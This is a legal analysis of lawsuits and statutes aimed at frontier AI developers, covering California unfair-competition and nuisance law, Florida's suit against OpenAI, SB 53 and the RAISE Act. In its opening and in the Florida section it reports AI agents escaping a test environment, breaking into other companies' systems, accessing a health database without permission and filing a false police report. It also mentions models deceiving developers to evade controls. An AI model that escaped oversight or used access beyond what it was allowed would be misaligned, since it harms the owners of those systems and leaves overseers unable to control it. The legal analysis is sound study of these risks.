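Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The complaint cites reports that developers then investigated thousands of other attacks and losses of control, including unauthorised access to a government health database and a false report to the police.

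The plaintiffs' larger fear is that more capable systems will help people make biological weapons, or will start improving themselves and become impossible to control. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two are attempts to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs say some of this has already happened and some is still to come, so a judge could accept part of the case and reject the rest.

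### How the UCL borrows other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A violation of almost any other law counts as an unlawful practice, and a private plaintiff can often sue over it under the UCL even if the other law gives her no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue supermarkets for selling cigarettes to minors, although the statute that made those sales a crime left enforcement to prosecutors.

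Private plaintiffs suing under the UCL can recover money that the defendant took from them or ask for an injunction, but they cannot get damages. These four groups want an injunction. A judge decides the case without a jury. The statute allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a plaintiff need not wait for the practice to begin. Negligence law has no comparable provision for someone who sues before any injury.

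The plaintiffs borrow from nuisance law, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). Those allegations resemble the definition of nuisance in section 3479 of California's Civil Code, which includes anything "injurious to health" and anything that obstructs the free use of property. The plaintiffs also call the companies' practices unfair. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, which would require the judge to consider the benefits of frontier AI.

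The plaintiffs benefit from suing in state court because Article III of the federal Constitution does not apply there. The companies may also find it hard to move the case to federal court. A defendant can usually move a purely state-law claim there only if the parties come from different states and no defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

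### Lost money or property

The UCL has its own standing rule. Until 2004 almost anyone could sue on behalf of the public. That year voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice it challenges. An organisation must show its own loss and cannot rely on its members' losses, as the California Supreme Court repeated in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). Public Citizen therefore cannot add up the risks to its members the way the Natural Resources Defense Council did in its case about the ozone layer.

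The court did accept a different kind of loss in that decision. Aetna, a health insurer, disciplined doctors in its network who referred patients outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents about 37,000 doctors, estimated that it had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to investigating the policy, advising members and opposing it (Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc*). Two lower courts held that this was not enough for standing, but Justice Evans, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that it could be. An organisation qualifies if it already had a genuine mission, it spends money responding to a practice that threatens that mission, and the spending is separate from the cost of suing (Severson & Werson's *California Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of California, Inc*). The loss only has to be more than trivial. If staff time cost $50 an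 hour, the association lost between $10,000 and $12,500.

According to Horvitz & Levy's *CMA's standing to sue health insurer under the UCL* (2026), the court found only that the association's standing was an issue for trial. The AI plaintiffs will likewise eventually need staff records and budgets to prove their standing.

Some of the four groups will find this easier than others. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks, which is close to what the doctors' association did. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder argument to make. It began in June 2025 and exists to educate the public about the risks of advanced AI, according to the *Alliance for Secure AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, so it would probably have spent the money on warnings about AI anyway. It may still be able to point to particular projects that it dropped after the July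 incident. The case can continue if any one of the groups qualifies.

The companies can argue that *Aetna* is out of date. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and in 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that an organisation cannot give itself standing simply by spending money. But a San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Aetna* until the California Supreme Court changes it, so this is mainly an argument for a later appeal.

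Causation may be a bigger problem at trial. The plaintiffs must show that they lost the money because of the practice they challenge. It is not obvious that anything Meta did caused them to spend staff time on the OpenAI incident, and even less obvious that a superintelligence nobody has built did. According to Swenson, the groups say they diverted resources because of the harms threatened by each company's models. That claim looks like an attempt to address the causation problem in advance. If they can prove it for only some of the companies, they may lose the others as defendants.

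### Is a computer break-in a public nuisance?

Section 3480 of the Civil Code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. A polluted river easily meets that definition, but a court could treat thousands of break-ins, each with its own victim, as separate private wrongs. The plaintiffs would argue that the break-ins share a common source because they all stem from models that their makers cannot control.

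The companies might also deny that the break-ins interfered with property. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent e-mails criticising Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because the messages neither damaged them nor impaired their functioning. An AI agent that reads a database without permission may likewise leave it working as before. An agent that breaks into a running system can do more harm, since the owner may have to take the system offline and repair it. *Hamidi* was about trespass, not nuisance, so it could guide the judge but would not be binding.

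Special injury would be harder for the plaintiffs to show. Section 3493 lets a private person sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious" to her, "but not otherwise", and a nonprofit whose own computers were untouched would struggle to meet that test. The plaintiffs could answer that they are suing under the UCL, which requires only lost money or property. Maintaining a public nuisance is also a crime in California, so they could compare themselves to the company that sued over cigarettes. But the California Supreme Court has said that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to get around a law that actually bars her claim, and "but not otherwise" sounds like a bar. The companies have good reason to raise this early, because it could defeat the nuisance theory before anyone argues about AI.

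### From past break-ins to a larger harm

California judges can forbid a nuisance before it begins, but they want evidence. In a dispute over a Korean Presbyterian church in 2000, a state appeals court said that an injunction cannot rest on "fears about something that may happen in the future". It required a realistic prospect that the defendant intended to do what the order would forbid. The AI plaintiffs easily meet that requirement, because the companies say they intend to build more capable models. It is uncertain whether those models will cause the harm.

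The plaintiffs have an ordinary case over the break-ins themselves. A judge can enjoin past misconduct under the UCL if it is likely to continue, and if developers really had thousands of incidents within a few months, more are highly probable. That would support an order to prevent break-ins but would not by itself justify a freeze, since a judge should fit the order to the harm the plaintiff has proved.

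To argue from present harms to future ones, the plaintiffs need to show that both have the same cause. They say that developers do not understand their systems well enough to make them behave as intended, and that the same defect will do more damage as the systems become more capable. The argument is reasonable and resembles the village's case at Wilsonville, where existing smells and spills came from the same dump as the feared poisoning. Hetzscholdt objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Engineers do not fully understand aircraft or drugs either, but they can test them and limit how people use them.

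The argument also works better for some catastrophes than for others. No one else has to act if a model escapes and does the damage itself, but a biological attack requires a person who wants to kill, as well as materials and a laboratory. California cities faced a similar difficulty when they sued gun manufacturers for public nuisance and unfair competition. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), a state appeals court ruled for the manufacturers because the cities had no evidence connecting the companies' sales practices to guns reaching criminals.

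California also has an old example of an injunction that closed most of an industry, hydraulic mining in the Sierra Nevada. In the 1870s the miners were washing away hillsides with jets of water, and the debris buried farms and raised riverbeds downstream. In *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* (1884), a federal judge, Lorenzo Sawyer, ordered several companies to stop dumping debris into the rivers. Part of the danger was still in the future, because a large amount of debris remained in the canyons. But the farmers had watched the same gravel come down the same rivers for years, so nobody had to infer a flood from a much smaller event of a different kind.

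### What the executives' warnings prove

The plaintiffs can quote the defendants on the dangers of AI, whereas defendants in toxic exposure cases usually deny that their product is dangerous. According to the complaint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly". Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was much milder, acknowledging "many important concerns".

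Hearsay rules generally exclude statements made outside court, but California lets a party's own statements be used against it. A chief executive can normally speak for his company, so Amodei's estimate should be usable against Anthropic, though that doesn't make it evidence against Meta. Some of the quotations are also old; Altman made his remark before he co-founded OpenAI.

The statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger. Their knowledge matters if the judge is weighing fairness. It was also important in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous.

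They are weaker evidence of how probable the danger is. Amodei's 25% has no time limit, covers all developers, and may include bad outcomes that kill nobody. Even if a judge accepted it as the probability of a catastrophe, it would be too low for the "highly probable" test the Illinois court used in the Wilsonville case. Under a sliding scale, it would be more than enough to justify an expensive order if the order removed the danger.

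That proviso matters, because a judge needs to know how much an order would reduce the risk:

Reduction in risk = *P* × *s* × *e*

*P* is the probability of catastrophe without the order, *s* is the share of it that comes from these five companies' future systems, and *e* is the fraction of that share the order would prevent rather than delay or move elsewhere. Suppose *P* is 25%, *s* is 50% and *e* is 10%. The order then reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125 billion if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If *P* is 1% and the other values stay the same, the order is worth $5 billion. Amodei's estimate does not cover *s* or *e*.

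The complaint also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic would find it difficult to dismiss the statement as careless. But lawyers fill such documents with anything that might go wrong, and the passage is about the size of the harm, not its likelihood. It best supports the argument that damages would come too late, because if insurers together could not cover the loss, the company probably couldn't either.

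### No record of catastrophes to count

Insurers estimate the risk of a flood or a fire from past floods and fires. No AI catastrophe has occurred, but that gives a judge little evidence about how likely one is. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were constant, four years without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any annual chance up to 53%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The chance probably isn't constant, since the models keep changing.

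The break-ins provide some data, but it is difficult to get from small incidents to large ones. For many kinds of disaster, the number of events falls in a fairly regular way as the damage increases. Suppose there were 1,000 AI incidents in a year that each did at least $10,000 of damage. The expected number that did at least *x* dollars of damage might then be:

*N*(*x*) = 1,000 × (10,000 / *x*)^*α*

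The exponent *α* measures how quickly large incidents become rare. A $10 billion incident would happen once every thousand years if *α* = 1, but once a year if *α* = 0.5. Nobody can estimate *α* well without having seen some large incidents. The pattern might not hold for AI at all, particularly if a self-improving system would be a new kind of danger.

An expert who offered a precise probability would also have to persuade the judge to admit it. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinions based on speculation. The expert in that case had said a small dental implant company might have earned up to $1 billion in profits if the university had run a clinical trial properly. A judge might exclude a survey of AI researchers' guesses for the same reason. Tests showing how often a model disobeys instructions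 or escapes from a controlled environment would be more convincing, since the other side can examine the method and try to repeat the result.

### An order before trial

Because a trial may be years away and the companies release new models every few months, an interim order could matter more than the final one.

California's test for such orders is more flexible than the federal one. A judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, and compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order to the harm the defendant would suffer with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, as long as the plaintiff has some possibility of winning. In federal court, under *Winter*, the groups would also have to show that irreparable harm was likely. The California Supreme Court applied the state test in *Butt v. State of California* (1992), where a school district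 near San Francisco had run out of money and was about to close its schools six weeks early. The court upheld an order, obtained by parents, that required the state to keep the schools open.

The harm still has to be one that could happen before the trial ends, so a danger ten years off does not justify an order this winter. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a dangerous model may be impossible to recall after its release, so the last chance to prevent the harm could come well before the harm itself. In September, after Florida asked a judge to restrain OpenAI, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That makes an interim order against OpenAI look less urgent, but it also makes it harder for the companies to argue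 that a pause is unworkable.

Money is another obstacle. A private plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in California must usually post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, though state governments are exempt. If a freeze cost the five companies a combined $1 billion a month, a year's losses would be $12 billion. A judge can excuse a plaintiff who cannot afford a bond, but might hesitate to impose losses of that size with nothing to cover them.

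### Whether a judge should run an industry

California judges may decline to decide a UCL case if an injunction would require them to set complex economic policy, do an agency's work, or take on supervision they are badly placed to do. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), patients complained that nursing homes provided fewer hours of nursing care than state law required. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because a judge would have had to work out the required hours for each home and keep checking them, and a state health department already had that job.

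A freeze on frontier AI would be a much larger undertaking than a nursing-hours rule. The judge would have to decide whether each new model was more capable than the old ones and, under the second order, how far a human was actually directing the research. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have substantial evidence of safety problems but calls the injunction "considerably more difficult" to justify.

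The companies can add that California's legislature has already chosen a policy. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit how capable their models may be. However, the California Supreme Court has held that a law is a defence under the UCL only if it makes the conduct lawful, not if it merely fails to forbid it. Courts are also less willing to abstain if no one else can act. In *Klein v. Chevron U.S.A.* (2012), an appeals court revived claims about petrol that expanded in the heat, partly because the motorists had no other effective remedy. No California agency has the power to stop a dangerous training run, so *Klein* may be the plaintiffs' best answer to *Alvarado*.

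### Federal law and free speech

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. But Congress has not regulated frontier AI, and Swenson reports that President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves. A federal preference for leaving an industry alone does not usually override state law. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining even though federal law covers much of the nuclear industry.

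The companies would have a somewhat better argument from foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with other countries. The Trump administration says that heavy regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with China. The plaintiffs could reply that the closest thing to such an agreement here is a voluntary accord with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026, and it has no sanctions (EconoTimes). A federal statute could quickly change this analysis.

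The companies would argue that models produce text and that an order against releasing one is a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it occurs. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI. Musk's company xAI argues that a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data compels them to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). In 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, another federal judge declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech.

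*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is a useful precedent for the plaintiffs. A federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning makes an order that stops AI agents from breaking into computers easy to defend. A freeze on every kind of capability would also block a model that writes better novels, so a judge would want to know why a narrower order would not be enough.

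### Lost benefits and other developers

The companies will say that a freeze would delay new medicines and better software. The plaintiffs can reply that everyone would keep the systems available on 12 November and would lose only the improvements in later systems. That loss could still be large, because AI is improving quickly. A freeze might also block some safety work. If a company built a model that was both more capable and easier to control, the order as written would keep the older, less controllable one in use.

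Judge Otake told Hunt that an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to operate. Suing five companies reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since no California judge can effectively restrain a developer in China. If the strongest developer outside the order is a year behind, a freeze would keep the most capable models off the market for about a year, after which the danger would return from a company the plaintiffs cannot sue. That year might be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but the plaintiffs would have to explain what would happen during it. The UCL also may not cover SpaceX, because it does not normally apply to conduct wholly outside California.

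### Orders short of a freeze

| Possible order | Harm it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No systems more capable than those of 12 November | Dangers from the five companies' later models | No agreed measure of overall capability |
| No research directed by AI alone | Self-improvement that people cannot control | Deciding how much human direction is enough |
| No new models without outside review | Release of models that reviewers find unsafe | Choosing the reviewers and the standard |
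| Secure testing and prompt reports of escapes | More incidents like the one in July | Does little about misuse by people |

An injunction has to be clear, since a company that disobeys it can be punished for contempt. "More capable" is unclear because one model may be better than another at programming and worse at chemistry. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. An earlier suit against OpenAI included an even vaguer request. According to the Daily Dot, it sought safety measures that would stop the technology "from surpassing human intelligence".

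Other governments have asked for less than a freeze. Florida wants outside oversight of OpenAI's new models. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal. The condition is sensible in principle, but a judge would have trouble deciding whether OpenAI had met it.

The September accord may be a better starting point. It calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks while they train and deploy their models. A judge could order the signatories to do so by a fixed date and to report the results. Such an order would burden the companies less than a freeze, and they could hardly argue that their own commitments were unworkable. It would also produce some of the evidence the plaintiffs lack. For the break-ins, the facts best support an order for secure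 testing and prompt reporting, which would also be the easiest to enforce.

A settlement on these lines could expose the developers to antitrust claims if they jointly promised the nonprofits that they would build less. In a separate case, plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). An order that a judge imposed after a contested hearing would be safer for the developers, because they would be obeying a court rather than making a deal with each other.

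## Florida's suit against OpenAI: when the state sues

On 1 June 2026, five months before the four nonprofits sued in San Francisco, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The nonprofits must prove that the companies' practices cost them money or property, but Uthmeier sues on behalf of the public, so he does not have to prove any loss of his own. He still has to show that OpenAI is breaking a law or causing a nuisance.

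### Ten counts

*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names five OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants. Four of its ten counts rely on Florida's consumer protection statute, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They allege that OpenAI engaged in unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Five more counts are torts: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The tenth, public nuisance, rests on the conduct described in the other nine.

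Most of the complaint is about harm that Florida says has already happened. In 2025 a student at Florida State University killed two people and injured six in a shooting. The state alleges that he had asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to attract national attention, when the student union was busiest, and how his gun worked. It also blames ChatGPT for suicides, for addiction among teenagers, and for a decline in users' ability to think.

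These allegations vary in strength. Several of the deaths occurred in other states or in Canada, so they help show what OpenAI knew but do less to prove harm to Floridians. The evidence of cognitive decline is thin. One study the state relies on recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, but weaker activity while using a chatbot does not prove lasting damage.

Florida mostly claims that the same harms will continue. The state mentions human extinction only briefly. It quotes Altman's 2015 warning that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, and his remark that he keeps guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks. In the design-defect count, it argues that the danger of extinction, which OpenAI acknowledges, outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. It gives no probability of extinction and does not explain how ChatGPT could cause it.

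In June, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from practices the state calls unlawful, from making misleading statements about ChatGPT's risks, and from collecting young children's data without consent, but not from training new models. It also wants damages, money to abate the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, though a judge might count violations differently.

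### The September motion

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to the federal children's privacy law raised a federal question, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state replied that all its claims arose under Florida law. A federal judge agreed that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. OpenAI also could not rely on being based in a different state from the plaintiff, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

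On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that went well beyond the complaint. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Uthmeier also wants to stop the chatbot from speaking in the first person and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

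To support the part of its motion about new models, the state cited the behaviour of OpenAI's agents instead of ChatGPT's conversations. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The state also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported.

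The gap between the motion and the complaint is a problem for the state. A temporary order is meant to protect the plaintiff until the court can grant a final one, so it should normally provide the same kind of relief. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that principle in *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), when it threw out a temporary freeze on a company's assets because the final judgment could not have dealt with them. Florida accused OpenAI in June of offering a product without adequate safety testing, but that accusation concerns ChatGPT as Floridians use it. The motion concerns models that OpenAI has not yet built and will probably build in other states. Uthmeier could amend the complaint to close the gap. A judge who wanted to stay closer to Florida's own interests could bar OpenAI from offering an unreviewed model to people in the state.

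Uthmeier's lawyers also argue that OpenAI has already endorsed the order. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, as quoted by Stan. OpenAI told Walker and Lotz that it wants industry-wide policies and "not just one company". That is a fair answer, since a company can support a slowdown that also binds its rivals without agreeing to stop alone.

### Suing for the public

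The special-injury rule exists to limit private suits. Public nuisance began in England as a crime, such as blocking the king's highway, and the Crown's officers dealt with it. If everyone delayed by a blocked road could sue, one fallen tree might lead to hundreds of lawsuits. Judges therefore let a private person sue only if she had suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public, for instance by falling over the tree. An attorney general brings one suit for everyone, so there is no reason to require him to show a special injury.

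Section 60.05 of the Florida Statutes lets the attorney general, or any citizen of the county, sue in the state's name to stop a nuisance. But it applies to nuisances as defined in section 823.05, which is mainly about buildings and other places that endanger health or morals. A chatbot is not obviously a place, so Uthmeier may need the judge-made nuisance law he also relies on, which has no such limit.

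Officials also have advantages when they ask for an injunction. After *Winter*, a private plaintiff in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeals court said that judges presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its power to protect the public. Section 60.05 lets a judge grant a temporary order without a bond. The consumer protection statute lets the attorney general sue anyone "likely to violate" it, and the judge can impose reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities.

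Under these rules, Uthmeier has to prove a violation, or a likely one, but largely does not have to prove how probable a disaster is. That helps him a great deal with children's data, where the law is specific, but much less with new models, because no Florida statute prohibits training one. He would have to show that the training is itself a nuisance or an unfair practice, which would require evidence about the danger.

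A judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to abate it, or get rid of it. The defendant may have to stop what it is doing or repair the damage, as at Wilsonville, or pay someone else to repair it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California lead paint case, the trial judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and make them safe. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Unlike damages, which pay for past losses, the money was meant to protect children who had not yet been poisoned. But the paint was already on the walls, where inspectors could test for it, while a judge asked to abate the danger from a future AI model would have nothing comparable to remove.

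### Nuisance law and lawful products

The main obstacle to Florida's nuisance claim is that many judges refuse to apply nuisance law to companies that make or sell lawful products. Oklahoma's highest court gave the best-known recent statement of that view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The state had sued over the marketing of opioid painkillers, and a trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million towards one year of treatment and prevention programmes. The highest court reversed the award five to one.

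Its majority gave three reasons. A dangerous product usually injures individuals rather than interfering with a right that the public shares, such as the right to clean water. A manufacturer loses control of its product after selling it, so it cannot stop the harm. And a manufacturer might otherwise remain liable for a product indefinitely. The judges also thought that the legislature should make the policy choices needed to address a problem as large as opioid addiction. Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the opioids in the state, but the award would have made it pay to repair damage that other companies had helped to cause.

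In December 2024 Ohio's highest court ruled the same way on narrower grounds, in a case where two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The court held that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, even when the plaintiff seeks abatement rather than damages. The decision depends on that statute's wording, so it is of limited use to OpenAI in Florida.

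Other courts have let nuisance claims over products proceed. In *State ex rel. Jennings v. Monsanto* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court revived the state's claim over PCBs, toxic chemicals that Monsanto had sold to other companies and that ended up in Delaware's waters. The state alleged that Monsanto had kept selling PCBs knowing they would pollute, and the court held that this could be enough even though Monsanto no longer controlled the chemicals. In October 2025, a federal appeals court revived a West Virginia city and county's nuisance suit against three opioid distributors. It had to predict how West Virginia's highest court would rule, because that court had declined to decide the issue.

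Florida's precedents are mixed. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), an appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers. The county wanted the court to order the companies to make guns safer, and the judges regarded this as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. That reasoning counts heavily against an order to build AI models only with independent guardrails. But Florida's opioid suit against Walgreens, which included a nuisance claim, reached trial in 2022 before the company settled for $683 million.

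The Oklahoma court's reasoning fits ChatGPT less well than it fits a pill. OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT after selling it, because it runs the chatbot on its own computers, can change its behaviour for every user at once, and can block a particular account, as it did with the alleged stalker's. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has a much better argument that it has lost control.

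OpenAI's other defences may also conflict with this one. In three private suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a judge in the state's case agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's claims for defective design and failure to warn would probably fail. But OpenAI could then hardly claim the protection that some courts give to sellers of lawful products. Its argument about the shooter's own choice is stronger, and resembles the one that succeeded for gun manufacturers in California. But it is no defence to the claims about misleading statements or children's data, because those violations would be complete before anyone was hurt.

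An order based on those claims would also be limited, because a company that must stop calling its chatbot safe can keep building dangerous systems if it describes them honestly.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A legislature can avoid the argument over nuisance by requiring precautions and making it a violation to omit them. California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

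The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The attorney general can sue before any such incident happens. Even the duty to report "critical safety incidents" can apply when nobody is hurt. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

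A judge in a case under SB 53 would decide whether the developer published its framework, followed it, told the truth and made the required reports. She would not have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The 1984 injunction against the engineered bacteria rested on a similar question about a federal agency's paperwork, but SB 53 applies to private companies.

New York's RAISE Act now works in much the same way. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and their amendments in early 2026 removed the prohibition.

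| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Where reports go | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
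| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that the law's main duties cover, and Florida's theoretical penalty of $200 million under an ordinary consumer statute is 200 times as large. A developer might rationally pay the fine if following its own framework would delay a profitable model by a month, although a public finding that it had broken its safety promises could cost it more than the fine.

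Neither statute gives members of the public a right to sue over a violation. The main exception in SB 53 allows employees to sue if they suffer retaliation after reporting a danger. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them for that model. The group could complain publicly and to the attorney general, but it could not sue under SB 53 itself.

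Neither statute sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training, or expressly empowers an official to halt a training run because the model may be unsafe. SB 53 provides for a penalty. SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction. California's attorney general might still try to get one by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the UCL, and New York's attorney general has a general power to seek orders against repeated illegality in business. Such an order could require a developer to follow its published framework, but it would stop a training run only if the developer had promised in that framework to stop.

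## Could a developer owe money before anyone is hurt?

The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not compensate anyone, so a business that has spent money because a developer endangered it has to rely on the law of damages to recover it. A hypothetical case shows the limits of that law.

A frontier AI developer keeps its newest model on a badly protected server, and criminals copy the model, which is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. A hospital group that has never dealt with the developer hears of the theft and hires specialists to search its systems every week for signs of an intruder. No attack has happened, but the group wants the developer to pay for the searches.

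Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious attack would cost the network $100 million, that the theft has raised the chance of one in the coming year from 2% to 5%, and that the searches cost $1.2 million a year and halve the expected loss.

### Medical monitoring without a patient

The closest doctrine is medical monitoring, and each thing a plaintiff must prove has a rough counterpart here.

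The first is exposure. Michael Buckley had breathed asbestos dust, and the families in Jackson Township had drunk polluted water. The stolen model is on a criminal's computer, and nothing from it has reached the hospitals, so this hospital network is no more exposed than any other. It would have a better case if its records showed that someone had used the model to probe its systems. Similarly, people whose stolen data has appeared on the dark web do better in court than those whose data has only been stolen.

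If better security would have prevented the theft, the developer would have a weak defence in arguing that criminals, not its own carelessness, created the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and proposes holding AI companies responsible in a similar way.

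The network must also show a significantly increased risk of serious harm. A rise from 2% to 5% is probably enough, because an attack on a hospital can kill patients. Hospitals have years of records of attacks, so an expert could compare the months before and after the theft. But criminals might have switched to another company's model in the same months, and a rise in attacks would not show which model they used.

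The requirement that a useful test exist is the easiest to meet. An intruder may spend weeks inside a network before doing any damage, so a search can find him in time to shut him out, much as a scan can find a tumour before it spreads.

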